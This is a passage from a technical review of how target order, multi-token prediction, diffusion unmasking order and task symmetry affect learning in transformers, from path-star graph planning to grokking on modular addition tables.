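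Multi-token prediction doesn't always work. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a network using it with four extra output layers failed on graphs with five paths of length five. A network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved the same graphs perfectly. Studies may disagree partly because their training data differ. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that several methods did well when trained on new graphs in every batch but worse when trained on the original fixed set of 200,000.

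A simpler remedy is to change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) copies a later part of the path into the training sequence before the first decision and keeps ordinary next-token training. Like reversal, this gives the model useful information about the path to the goal before it has to make that decision.

Masked diffusion models also reach near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths. But *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found their training unstable across eight random seeds. The paper attributes this to random masking, which trains the model on every order even though only orders that run backward from the goal give a reliable signal.

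### Do larger models escape the problem?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on a single path length and asked it for only the first node, with no written steps. They measured depth as the number of nodes after the start. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task at depth three but not at depth four. The shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had depth four, so the two studies agree for small networks.

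Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached depth five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached depth seven using examples in its prompt, with its hidden reasoning turned off. These are the greatest depths at which the models did detectably better than guessing, even if they weren't always right.

The small networks first learned to output any neighbor of the start node, then either learned the full search or memorized their training graphs. Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. Some that learned the search at depth five still did better than chance at depths six to eight, although training directly at those depths failed, so learning the search was harder than continuing it for a few more steps.

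When Xu and colleagues let a model write the path backward before answering, it solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. They see this as some support for monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model that can't plan far ahead silently has to write its plan down. The evidence comes from one artificial task, and they caution that other kinds of reasoning may have different limits.

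### Can reinforcement learning find the path?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers that it generates itself, so it avoids teacher forcing on a supplied answer. But the model gets no reward unless it sometimes succeeds. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 16 attempts at each of 50 graphs before training and solved none of them. Each graph had 25 paths, so choosing a path at random on each attempt would have solved almost half of the graphs. The model already favored wrong paths, so it found correct answers less often than random guessing would.

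Easier examples can provide the first rewards. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task with two separate chains. The model must name the end of the chain that contains a given node. It can write intermediate nodes, but only the final answer earns a reward. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain step by step if enough training examples start near the end. Without such examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. This agrees with Frydenlund's finding that mixed path lengths help, though here the model writes its steps down.

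*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a transformer trained by supervised learning on example paths tends to rely on memorization, because it doesn't learn to combine known connections into a complete record of which nodes can reach which. It attributes reinforcement learning's better generalization to exploration.

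### When memorizing the graph helps

The failure also depends on whether the network gets the graph from the prompt or from memory. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge path-star graph for all training and testing. The network memorized the graph's edges during training, so the prompt contained only the goal. They trained it to find 75% of the paths and tested it on the rest, whose edges it had seen only one at a time.

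Next-token training now worked on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. Networks could predict the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when that node was their only path-finding target. They had learned to represent nodes on the same path by similar lists of numbers, so finding the first node took one comparison with the goal instead of a long chain of lookups.

Memorizing facts can help a network solve new problems. In the original task, networks memorized one answer per graph, which was useless for any other graph. The networks here memorized edges that every path-finding problem shared, and stored them in a way that revealed which nodes belonged together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this structure even after training on edges alone, and they don't have a full explanation for it.

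### From graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories can cause the same failure. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and is later revealed to have been a double agent. The writer has to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. During training, however, a model is given the betrayal and the backstory as input, which makes the resolution fairly easy to predict. They suspect that a model trained this way would learn to write arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations for them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

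Frydenlund is skeptical that it does, except in tasks that require rebuilding a graph from shuffled edges. The path-star task removes almost every clue that could help with the first decision. Its labels are meaningless, its paths all have the same length, and each example contains only one hard choice. Stories, by contrast, vary in length and contain many smaller plans, and their early passages often contain clues to what comes later. These features may supply the easier cases that the original graphs lack.

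Multi-token prediction has improved results on mathematics and programming, and Huang and colleagues note that developers have adopted it in leading models such as DeepSeek-V3. It raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. The puzzle result suggests that the benefits extend beyond graphs, but gains on general benchmarks could have other causes.

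The most plausible counterpart in ordinary text is a solution that states its answer before the derivation. The answer depends on the whole calculation, while each line of the derivation is easier to predict because the model can use the lines before it. Training on such text could teach a model to continue derivations without teaching it to produce the answer first. The path-star experiments make this a reasonable prediction, but they don't measure how often it happens in language models trained on varied text.

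## Can a good order be found automatically?

People found the good orders described so far, such as last digit first for sums and goal first for paths, because they already understood the task. For an unfamiliar task, someone has to search, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the length of the answer. An answer of 13 tokens can be written in about 6.2 billion orders, and testing each one properly takes a full training run.

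In *Chain of Thought in Order* (later retitled *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*), Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) looked for a test that needs less computation. They started with tasks whose best order they knew, so that they could check the search's results.

### Totals that lose information

One of these tasks is the running total mentioned earlier, which never drops below zero:

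y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = max(xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, 0) after that

For the input 4, −7, 3, 2, −6, the totals are 4, 0, 3, 5, 0.

In reverse order, the model has to do the whole calculation to write the final 0. It then has to start again from the first input to find the previous total, 5, because the last input is −6 and any total from 0 to 6 before it would have led to 0. The next two steps are easy because subtracting the input from a positive total gives the total before it, so 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 3 = 0.

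Another task adds squares modulo 19 and writes the results as numbers from −9 to 9:

yᵢ = (xᵢ² + yᵢ₋₁²) mod 19

Here every step backward is ambiguous. If an entry is −9 and its input is 3, the square of the previous entry is 1, so the previous entry could be 1 or −1.

Sato and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 100,000 examples for ten epochs and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. With 20 entries, networks trained on the running total got 99.6% of new inputs right in forward order and 5.6% in reverse. Networks trained on the squares got 100% and 0.1%, and those trained on four other tasks of this kind got 100% in forward order and at most 9.4% in reverse.

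One argument is that writing L entries takes a number of operations proportional to L in forward order and to L² in reverse, because in reverse the model has to recompute each entry from the start. This overstates the number of reverse-order operations for the running total, where the model can often get an entry by subtracting from the one it just wrote.

The appendix gives held-out losses and success rates but no final training accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the networks trained in reverse failed to fit their examples or memorized them. Failure to fit is more likely, because ten epochs leave little time to memorize 100,000 long answers.

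### Ranking orders by early loss

The search relies on the fact that networks tend to learn easy patterns first. Sato and colleagues train a small network for one epoch on examples written in many candidate orders, then measure its held-out loss on each order. The order with the lowest loss should be the easiest, so they then train a larger network on that order alone. Vinyals and colleagues also began with a mixture of orders in their 2015 search, but they chose an order for each example rather than one for the whole task.

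The search works in two stages so that it can cover more orders than one network can compare. The first stage divides the target into a few large blocks, tries every arrangement of the blocks and keeps the best candidates, then repeats this with more blocks. The second rearranges tokens within short blocks and moves the blocks around. On 13-entry running totals, the first stage ended with an almost completely reversed order, which gave 6.6% accuracy after full training. The second stage turned it into the forward order, which gave 99.2%.

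Letting training adjust the order directly did not work. Gradual adjustment requires a soft permutation, in which each position holds a weighted blend of several tokens. Earlier positions therefore contained parts of tokens the network had yet to predict, and the loss fell because the network could read the answer from its input.

The search also rediscovered the last-digit-first order for multiplication without any information about carries. With ten-digit answers, a network trained in that order got 100% of new products right.

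The search's success depended on the task and the starting candidates. Starting from random orders, it solved the running total at length 13 but not the other recurrences. Starting from candidates built from blocks of the forward and reverse orders, it recovered the forward order at length 40 for two of the six tasks. These candidates already contained long stretches in the right order, so the search had much less to find than if it had started from random orders among the roughly 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders of 40 tokens.

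### When early loss is misleading

In one task, each entry is the cube of the previous one plus the next input, modulo 19. Networks learn it perfectly in forward order, but the search from random candidates did not find that order even at length 10. The search's second stage replaced an order that gave 6.4% accuracy with the exact reverse, which gave 0.3%.

To test how reliable the ranking is, Sato and colleagues placed the forward order among 127 random ones and repeated the ranking with 27 network designs. The forward order ranked first with every design for running totals of length 50, but with only 22% of the designs for the cubes.

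They also trained networks fully on each candidate order at length 30 and compared the results with the early ranking. The rank correlation was 0.92 for the running total but only 0.20 for the cubes. They therefore recommend early loss for screening candidates, not for predicting final accuracy. The early ranking probably fails on some tasks because networks make almost no progress on them during the first epoch in any order, so early loss can't distinguish the orders.

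The search is much faster than testing every order, but slower than a single training run. At length 10, it took 4,424 seconds, about five times as long as one full training run. Training separately on all 3.6 million orders would take about a century on the same hardware. At length 40, the search took about 30 times as long as a training run.

### Orders that all respect the dependencies

In the tasks above, the best order simply follows the calculation. Sato and colleagues also tested delay systems, in which the calculation leaves many orders open. Four numbers, a, b, c and d, change over time, and each new value depends on values from the previous two steps. In one system, for instance,

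a(t + 2) = max(b(t + 1) + d(t), 0)

The four values at a given step don't depend on one another, so the model can write them in any order once it has the earlier steps. It can also write some values from a later step before finishing the current one. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved in this system. In every order except the complete reverse, each value comes after the values it depends on.

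| Target order | 9 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps interleaved where dependencies allow | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Step by step: b, a, d, c | 84.6 | 46.3 |
| Step by step: a, b, c, d | 73.3 | 0.3 |
| Step by step: a, d, b, c | 63.0 | 39.3 |
| Complete reverse | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Comparing early losses correctly identified the interleaved order. In a version with all arithmetic modulo 19, however, early loss was almost no help, because it differed by only 0.02 across five hand-designed orders. The best of the five reached 100%. The full search selected two other orders that were also consistent with the dependencies, and both ended at 0%.

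These orders differ only in how far each value is from the values it depends on. Each value takes the same operations in every order, and the values it depends on are always available, so a difference in computation can't explain this gap. Training may have stalled in some runs, in which case a different order could do best with other random starting weights.

In a system that mixed several kinds of arithmetic, two orders with early losses of 2.46 and 2.48 finished at 1.4% and 64.5%. The search did better there, finding an order that reached 76.1%, higher than any of the five hand-designed orders. Knowing which values depend on which therefore rules out bad orders but doesn't identify the best one.

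### Ordering digits by information

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, choose the order of the positions in an arithmetic answer by counting, without training a network. They measure the mutual information between the whole input and each position, put the position with the most information first, add it to the input, and repeat for the remaining positions.

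The paper's worked example uses three sums: 12 + 34 = 046, 55 + 66 = 121 and 07 + 08 = 015. The first digits of the answers are 0, 1 and 0, the second digits are 4, 2 and 1, and the third digits are 6, 1 and 5. By the paper's formula, the first digit has 0.64 nats of mutual information with the input, and the other two have ln 3, or 1.10 nats, each, so the first digit goes last.

In arithmetic, this rule amounts to sorting the digits by how evenly their values are distributed. The input fully determines the answer, so the mutual information between the input and a digit equals the digit's entropy, which is highest when all its values are equally common. Adding the chosen digits to the input doesn't change this, because the input already determines them.

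This rule doesn't take carries into account. When two random three-digit numbers are added, the last three digits of the answer are each evenly spread, so the rule puts the leading digit last but doesn't determine the order of the other three. In multiplication, 27% of products end in 0, which makes the last digit less evenly spread than the tens digit, so the rule puts it after the tens digit.

Yang and colleagues compared the method with every possible order, from 6 orders for three-digit answers to 720 for six-digit ones. They trained small GPT-style networks from scratch on 90% of all possible problems and tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last task, the network must work out how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a group from the number of heads and the number of legs.

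| Task | Usual order | Reversed | By information | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 85.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 70.2 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 71.4 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 99.7 |
| Logarithm | 96.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Greatest common divisor | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Chickens and rabbits | 34.9 | 45.0 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
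| Average | 74.8 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 97.3 |

The method came close to the best order on average, but most of its lead over reversal comes from the chickens-and-rabbits puzzles. If the data include only solvable puzzles, there are just 650, which would leave 65 for testing.

These scores also partly measure learning speed. Yang and colleagues compared all the orders at the training step where the best one leveled off, so a slower order might have caught up later. Like Sato and colleagues, they report no training accuracy.

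The gaps were much smaller in a pretrained model. After fine-tuning on five of the tasks together, Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters) averaged 92.2% with the usual order, 95.0% with the reverse order and 96.0% with the order chosen by information. The last two orders are identical for logarithms and greatest common divisors, yet their scores on those tasks differed by 0.6 points. The one-point average lead over reversal is therefore not much larger than the variation between training runs.

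When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to multiply numbers of three to eight digits, it stayed accurate at greater lengths with the information-based order than with the other two, but it failed at the longest lengths with all three.

### Labels and ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to labeling text, which has no carry to suggest a natural order. The model decides yes or no for each of four labels, such as "toxic" and "insult", in a fixed sequence. Each position in the target therefore has its own label, unlike in an unordered list of tags.

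Across seven combinations of models and English datasets, label accuracy averaged 82.3% in the original order, 81.4% in reverse, 83.4% in the order chosen by information and 84.3% in the best of the 24 orders. On comments translated into Chinese, it averaged 74.2% in the original order, 72.9% in reverse and 76.3% in the order chosen by information. Reversal lowered the average in both languages, although it had helped a lot in arithmetic.

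Order seems to matter less here than in arithmetic, and part of the gap to the best order is probably luck. The English comment dataset had only 1,044 test examples, so the scores are noisy, and the best of 24 would look good even if all the orders were equally useful.

Ordinary sentences have too many possible orders to compare, so Yang and colleagues copied one informative word to the start of each sentence and left the rest unchanged. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 18.98 to 14.59. But the comparison is unfair to ordinary text, because the perplexity calculation left out the copied word even though it gave the model information about the rest of the sentence.

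Summarizing news articles is a fairer test because the model has to generate the copied words itself. The average overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.194 to 0.232. Choosing words by TF-IDF, an older measure that favors words common in one document and rare in others, gave 0.231, so how the words were chosen hardly mattered. On a set of language-understanding tests, the average score rose only from 0.778 to 0.786.

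### Choosing the order while writing

A fixed order can't suit every example if the easiest starting point varies. In Sudoku, the first cell that can be filled with certainty depends on the puzzle. A masked diffusion model can fill in hidden tokens in any order, so it can choose a different order for each puzzle.

This flexibility makes training harder. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), Kim, Shah and colleagues consider data in which some tokens are random and others are simple functions of them. Predicting the functions from the random tokens is easy, but recovering the random tokens from the functions can be like solving a large system of constraints. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, they prove that no efficient algorithm can solve a substantial share of these masked prediction problems when the amount of masking is within a certain range. The problem was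 milder in natural text, where one diffusion model had a loss of 3.17 when it predicted tokens from left to right and 3.25 in random order.

When the model writes an answer, it can avoid many of the hard problems by filling the easiest positions first. Kim and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next position. The first picks the position where the most likely token has the highest probability, and the second picks the one with the largest margin between the two most likely tokens. Suppose the model gives the digits 4 and 7 probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 in one position, and in another gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.45 and every other digit less than 0.10. The first rule chooses the first position, even though 4 and 7 are almost equally likely there, while the margin rule chooses the second.

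The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who owns what in a row of houses. The autoregressive models had 42 million parameters, and the diffusion models had 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order information | 9.7 | Not reported | 80.3 |
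| Autoregressive, trained on a solving order | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, highest probability | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, largest margin | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |

The three diffusion rows use the same trained network, so changing only the order in which it filled in the cells raised its Sudoku score from 6.9% to 89.5%. Its score with random order would have suggested that it had learned very little. The harder puzzles required guessing and backtracking or a strategy absent from the training puzzles, so solving half of them is good evidence that the network didn't just memorize. It also beat the autoregressive model that had received a suitable order for every training puzzle.

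*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation for diffusion models' success at Sudoku: they can use cells on both sides of the one they are filling. This may explain part of their lead over autoregressive models, but it can't explain the differences among the three diffusion rows.

### Learning which position to fill next

In 2026, several studies replaced the fixed rules with a trained one. For *Scheduling Thoughts*, researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter diffusion model on a million Sudoku puzzles, then trained a small network on 1,000 of them to choose the next cell. The model solved more puzzles with this network than with random order, the probability and margin rules, or an order based on human solving methods. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* reports that learned orders also beat fixed rules on logic problems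 and protein sequences, and that they improved the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA's results on code, language and reasoning.

A learned order isn't always better. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) trains a planner to imitate an order calculated using the correct answers. The planner improved results on two sets of math problems but did worse than the simple margin rule on Sudoku.

The strongest evidence against free order comes from reasoning in ordinary language. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compares diffusion models that choose their own order with similar models restricted to writing from left to right. With one attempt per problem, free order was competitive. Additional attempts helped the left-to-right models more, and those models also solved most of the problems that the free-order models solved.

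One possible reason is that always filling the most certain positions first postpones the decisions that could make the model's attempts differ. By the time the model reaches them, the surrounding text may leave only one choice. This does little harm in Sudoku, which has a single solution, but in a written argument it can rule out other approaches.

*OrderGPT* (2026) extracts a single order for a whole task from the attention patterns of a model trained on many orders, then uses that order for ordinary autoregressive training. This avoids searching for an order for every example, but the order can no longer be adapted to each puzzle.

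### Can a transformer restore the order itself?

If a transformer could rearrange tokens internally, the order in which it received them would matter less. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) study a simple version of this task in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The model receives a shuffled string and the permutation that shuffled it, and has to recover the original.

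They prove that a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, can't do this within the positions of its input, however many layers it has. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose the original string is AB and the model receives BA. To restore the string in place, the first position would have to hold A, which arrives only at the second. Every permutation that changes the order requires moving at least one item to an earlier position.

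The proof covers a simplified transformer that has attention layers but lacks the feed-forward layers of real models. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so adding them wouldn't let information move backward. More training data wouldn't remove the limit either, because the limit is on what the network can compute.

Two changes do remove this limitation. Two layers are enough if every position can use information from all the others. In a small experiment with strings of ten elements, a network with this access was almost perfect, while one without it did no better than guessing. Two layers are also enough in a decoder-only model if blank tokens follow the input, because those later positions can use everything before them.

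Language models normally write their answers after the input, which gives them this extra space. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent them from sorting a list or writing an answer in canonical order, but it does mean that a decoder-only model can't put its input into canonical order before it reaches the end of that input.

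## Does symmetry in the task help a network move from memorization to a rule?

A task symmetry links different questions, whereas the previous sections mostly concerned different ways to write one answer. For example, 12 + 35 and 35 + 12 have the same answer, so a network that has stored the answer to one could answer the other without learning to add.

Most experiments on this question use addition modulo a fixed number p. The network outputs the whole answer as a single token, so there is no target order to choose and no carry procedure to learn.

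### Grokking on addition tables

The table of sums modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Researchers train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did this in *Grokking* for addition and many other operations, using a transformer with about 400,000 parameters. When trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, the network fit its training examples in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and its accuracy on the other half became nearly perfect only at close to a million steps. They named this late rise in accuracy grokking.

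Smaller training sets made the delay longer. One table listed the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of this table, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%.

Power and colleagues also found that networks tended to need less of the table to learn operations where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as x + y, xy and x² + y², than similar operations where it does, such as x − y and x/y. They suspected that this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer can ignore the order of its inputs simply by ignoring position information.

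### Mirrored pairs can pass for learning

Suppose we train a network on a random half of the addition table. For a held-out sum such as 12 + 35, there is a 50% chance that its mirror image, 35 + 12, is in the training set. A lookup table that ignores input order would get the sums with stored mirror images right and guess on the rest, so it would score about 50% on held-out sums without doing any addition. Pure guessing would score 1%. In general, the lookup table's score is about equal to the share of the addition table used for training.

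A perfect score rules out the lookup, but a score of 50% doesn't, because the lookup can't produce an answer only when both versions of a sum are held out.

Mirrored pairs also affect comparisons between operations. A random half of the addition table contains about 75% of the distinct number pairs in at least one order. Mirrored pairs are harder to use in subtraction because 35 − 12 is the negative of 12 − 35, so the network has to learn which symbols are negatives of each other. This difference probably explains part of the 2022 finding.

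We can control for mirrored pairs by splitting the table so that both versions of a sum are in the same part, or by keeping the random split and separately scoring the held-out sums whose mirror images are also held out.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, used the first method with p = 97 and trained on half of the table. A transformer that grokked with a random split did not grok when mirrored pairs stayed together, although the network, optimizer and number of training examples were the same. Its held-out accuracy remained low for 150,000 epochs in a test repeated with ten random seeds.

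The new split also reduces the share of distinct sums that appear in training from 75% to 50%, so this doesn't mean that the network had been using a mirror lookup. To examine this, Tian and colleagues varied how many mirrored pairs stayed together and, separately, the size of a random training set.

| Training examples | Distinct sums covered | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50% of the table | 74.7% | Yes |
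| Random 45% | 69.5% | Yes |
| Random 40% | 63.7% | Incomplete |
| Half the table, 60% of mirrored pairs together | 68.0% | Yes |
| Half the table, 70% together | 64.8% | Incomplete |
| Half the table, all together | 50.0% | No |

In both series, grokking appeared somewhere between about 64% and 70% coverage, so the number of distinct sums predicted it better than the number of examples did. Training a network on 70% of the table with all mirrored pairs kept together would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the network should still grok.

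The threshold probably depends on the training method. Tian and colleagues did not use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained transformers with weight decay and a different update rule, and used both controls. When trained on a random 20% of the table for p = 113, all ten runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy on held-out sums, whereas a mirror lookup would have scored about 20%. Accuracy also rose on the held-out sums whose mirror images were held out too. With p = 61 and mirrored pairs kept together, nine of ten runs met criteria that included at least 99% final accuracy on held-out sums. Transformers can therefore learn modular addition without help from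 mirrored pairs.

A third option is to keep only one of a + b and b + a for every sum. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), this limited held-out accuracy to 85% for p = 53, but it also removed almost half of the data. Raising p to 75 restored the original number of examples, and accuracy improved substantially but stayed below 100%.

### Three stages of training

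Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, make the stronger claim that learning a task's symmetries is the main cause of grokking. They use "symmetry" broadly, to include rules that connect several examples. For addition, they consider commutativity, x + y = y + x, and associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z).

They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the table for each of six operations modulo 113. They also tested networks on the shortest distances between points in six kinds of graph, where the distances along a shortest route must add up, and on comparisons such as "John is older than Mary". In the comparisons, if A is less than B and B is less than C, then A must be less than C.

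According to Hwang and Park, training passes through three stages:

1. The network memorizes its training examples.
2. Its answers become consistent with the task's symmetries, and test accuracy becomes perfect.
3. The vectors that represent the inputs settle into a simple shape, such as a circle for modular addition.

To track the second stage in arithmetic, they compare the network's predictions for two expressions that should have the same answer. If P and Q are the two probability distributions over possible answers, the violation is

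D(P, Q) = ½ [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)], where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln(P(c)/Q(c))

and the sum runs over all possible answers c. The violation is zero when the distributions match. If the network gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 for 12 + 35, and reverses these probabilities for 35 + 12, the violation is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

They repeated each task with 20 random seeds and plotted the violation at different points in training. Runs with perfect test accuracy had low violations, and runs that had not yet generalized had higher ones. The boundary between the two groups was slightly blurred, but it appeared in all three kinds of task.

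They then tried to speed up generalization by adding the violation to the training loss, so that the network also learned to be consistent. This reduced the number of steps needed to reach perfect test accuracy more than the alternatives did. Losses that favored simpler representations also helped, but less. GrokFast, a method that amplifies slowly changing parts of the training signal, helped on some tasks and slowed training on others.

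Weight decay was not necessary for generalization. A two-layer network trained without it on 80% of the addition table reached perfect test accuracy. With the added symmetry losses, it did so up to about 100 times sooner.

### Does learning the symmetry cause grokking?

The three stages and the 20-run comparison are correlations, and part of the correlation is built in. A network that adds perfectly can't violate commutativity or associativity. The reverse is also nearly true for a network that fits enough of the table. Suppose it knows every sum that starts with 1 and obeys associativity. Then

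2 + b = (1 + 1) + b = 1 + (1 + b)

so the sums that start with 1 determine those that start with 2, then those that start with 3, and so on. For p = 113, 113 sums determine all 12,769. A random 30% of the table doesn't usually include a complete row, but it contains many more facts than this. Low violation combined with perfect training accuracy is therefore close to a restatement of having learned addition.

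A network can have low violation and still give wrong answers. One that answers 0 to every sum satisfies both laws, and the mirror lookup satisfies commutativity.

The timing is also inconclusive, because Hwang and Park's appendix classifies each checkpoint by whether the run has already reached perfect accuracy. The threshold therefore identifies networks that have generalized, but it doesn't show that a falling violation predicts generalization far in advance.

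The added losses are better evidence because Hwang and Park intervened in training and the outcome changed. But a commutativity loss can work in different ways depending on which answers the network already has:

| Versions of the sum in training | Effect of the commutativity loss |
|---|---|
| Both | Almost none once the network fits them |
| One | Passes the known answer to the held-out version |
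| Neither | Requires the same answer to both, without supplying it |

Hwang and Park don't specify which inputs they applied the added loss to, and they describe no control for mirrored pairs. If they applied it to sums that appear in training in only one order (a + b but not b + a), the loss gave the network the answers to about 30% of the held-out sums, and much of the speedup could come from this extra data.

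An earlier experiment has the same ambiguity. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), networks that had already fit their training examples did not treat a + b and b + a alike on those examples until they grokked. Penalizing the difference between the two outputs made training faster. Many of the reversed examples would have been held out of training, so the penalty may also have given the network their answers.

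*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports mixed results from adding mirrored examples to the training data. For addition with 5,000 original examples, the mirrored examples reduced the average time to grokking from 27,167 steps to 10,171, though the baseline varied by more than its average. With 4,000, they increased it from 15,359 to 31,699. For multiplication, they reduced it from 32,839 to 7,419 with 5,000 original examples, and with 4,000 the network grokked only when it had them. With 3,000, the network grokked neither operation, with or without them. Most of these results show no variation between runs, so they may each come from a single run.

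The associativity loss's effect is harder to explain as extra labels, because the loss connects sums that aren't mirror images. The interventions make it plausible that consistency across related inputs speeds up generalization, but they don't show that networks without the added losses grok because they learn the symmetry first. A stronger test would keep mirrored pairs together, apply the commutativity loss only to pairs with neither version in training, and compare it with an equally strong loss that enforces an irrelevant pattern.

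### When renaming the answers changes nothing

In modular addition, the order of the output labels can't matter if the network has a separate output for each answer. If we rename the answers so that every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 becomes a 3, the network can learn the new table in exactly the same way, with those two outputs exchanged.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove that reordering the class labels doesn't change the distribution of a two-layer network's results over random starting weights. Two particular runs may still differ. The starting weights have to be independent draws from the same distribution, and the training procedure has to treat all the classes alike. Under these conditions, sorting, reversing or shuffling the list of labels makes the task no easier or harder. The paper also gives a similar result for Adam, a common optimizer.

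Power and colleagues used the same idea to identify tasks that look different but are equivalent. Modulo 5, for example, the nonzero numbers are powers of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. Multiplying 4 by 3 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 5, or 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. If we rename each number as its exponent, multiplication modulo 5 becomes addition modulo 4. The two tasks are therefore the same for a network that receives numbers as abstract symbols.

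The proof implies that addition and subtraction are equally hard on average for the network that Mohamadi and colleagues study, although only addition is commutative. The network has separate inputs for the first number, a, and the second, b, so we can rename every b as −b without renaming a, which turns a + b into a − b.

A transformer usually represents a number by the same vector in both positions, so any renaming of the numbers has to apply to both. Such a renaming cannot make a commutative operation noncommutative. This supports the suspicion from 2022 that the benefit of a symmetric task depends on the architecture.

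Renaming can matter when the outputs are related to one another. If a network writes its answers in digits, 47 and 57 share the token 7, and the last digits of the answers follow a pattern that depends on the last digits of the inputs. Renaming 47 as 90 breaks that pattern. Renaming also matters if the network outputs a single number and trains on squared error, because when the target is 48, answering 47 gives a smaller error than answering 90. It can also matter for a pretrained language model, which has already learned different things about different number symbols.

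### How much of the table does a network need?

Mohamadi and colleagues use the renaming symmetry to explain why networks memorize first. Early in training, a wide network behaves approximately like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. The similarity measure is chosen before any data is used.

They prove that a kernel method that treats all renamings of the inputs and answers alike needs at least a fixed fraction of the table to do well, however large p is. Specifically, there is a constant C such that any such method trained on fewer than Cp² random examples has an expected squared error over the whole table at least half that of predicting zero everywhere.

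This is because the method learns the real addition table and its renamed versions equally well, so it can learn addition only if it can learn all of them. But n training examples give it only n sets of similarities to combine, too few to represent so many different tables. Symmetry hurts here because it is a property of the learner and contains no information about addition.

The theorem concerns squared error, and a method can have a large squared error while still giving the correct answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit applies to accuracy. The limit also holds only while the measure of similarity stays fixed. Ordinary training treats renamed tables alike throughout, but it stops being a kernel method once the network's internal features change, so the limit no longer applies.

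They prove that suitable two-layer networks in that later stage can generalize from roughly p^(5/3) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The required fraction of the table therefore shrinks as p grows, from about 22% (about 2,000 sums) at p = 97 to less than 5% (about 4.6 million sums) at p = 9,973.

Their experiments are consistent with this account. The measure of similarity used by the networks hardly changed until the networks had fit the training data, then changed a lot. Smaller starting weights, which force a network to change its features before it can fit the data, shortened the delay and could eliminate it.

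### The order of the training examples

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, changed example order, not target order, since each answer is still a single class.

The experiment trained networks to add modulo 9,973 on 300,000 of the 99 million possible sums, or 0.3%. Every network started from the same parameters and used the same training examples for up to 5,000 epochs.

| Example order | Final training result | Held-out accuracy |
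|---|---|---|
| Sorted by answer | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Reshuffled every epoch | Memorized | 0.30% |
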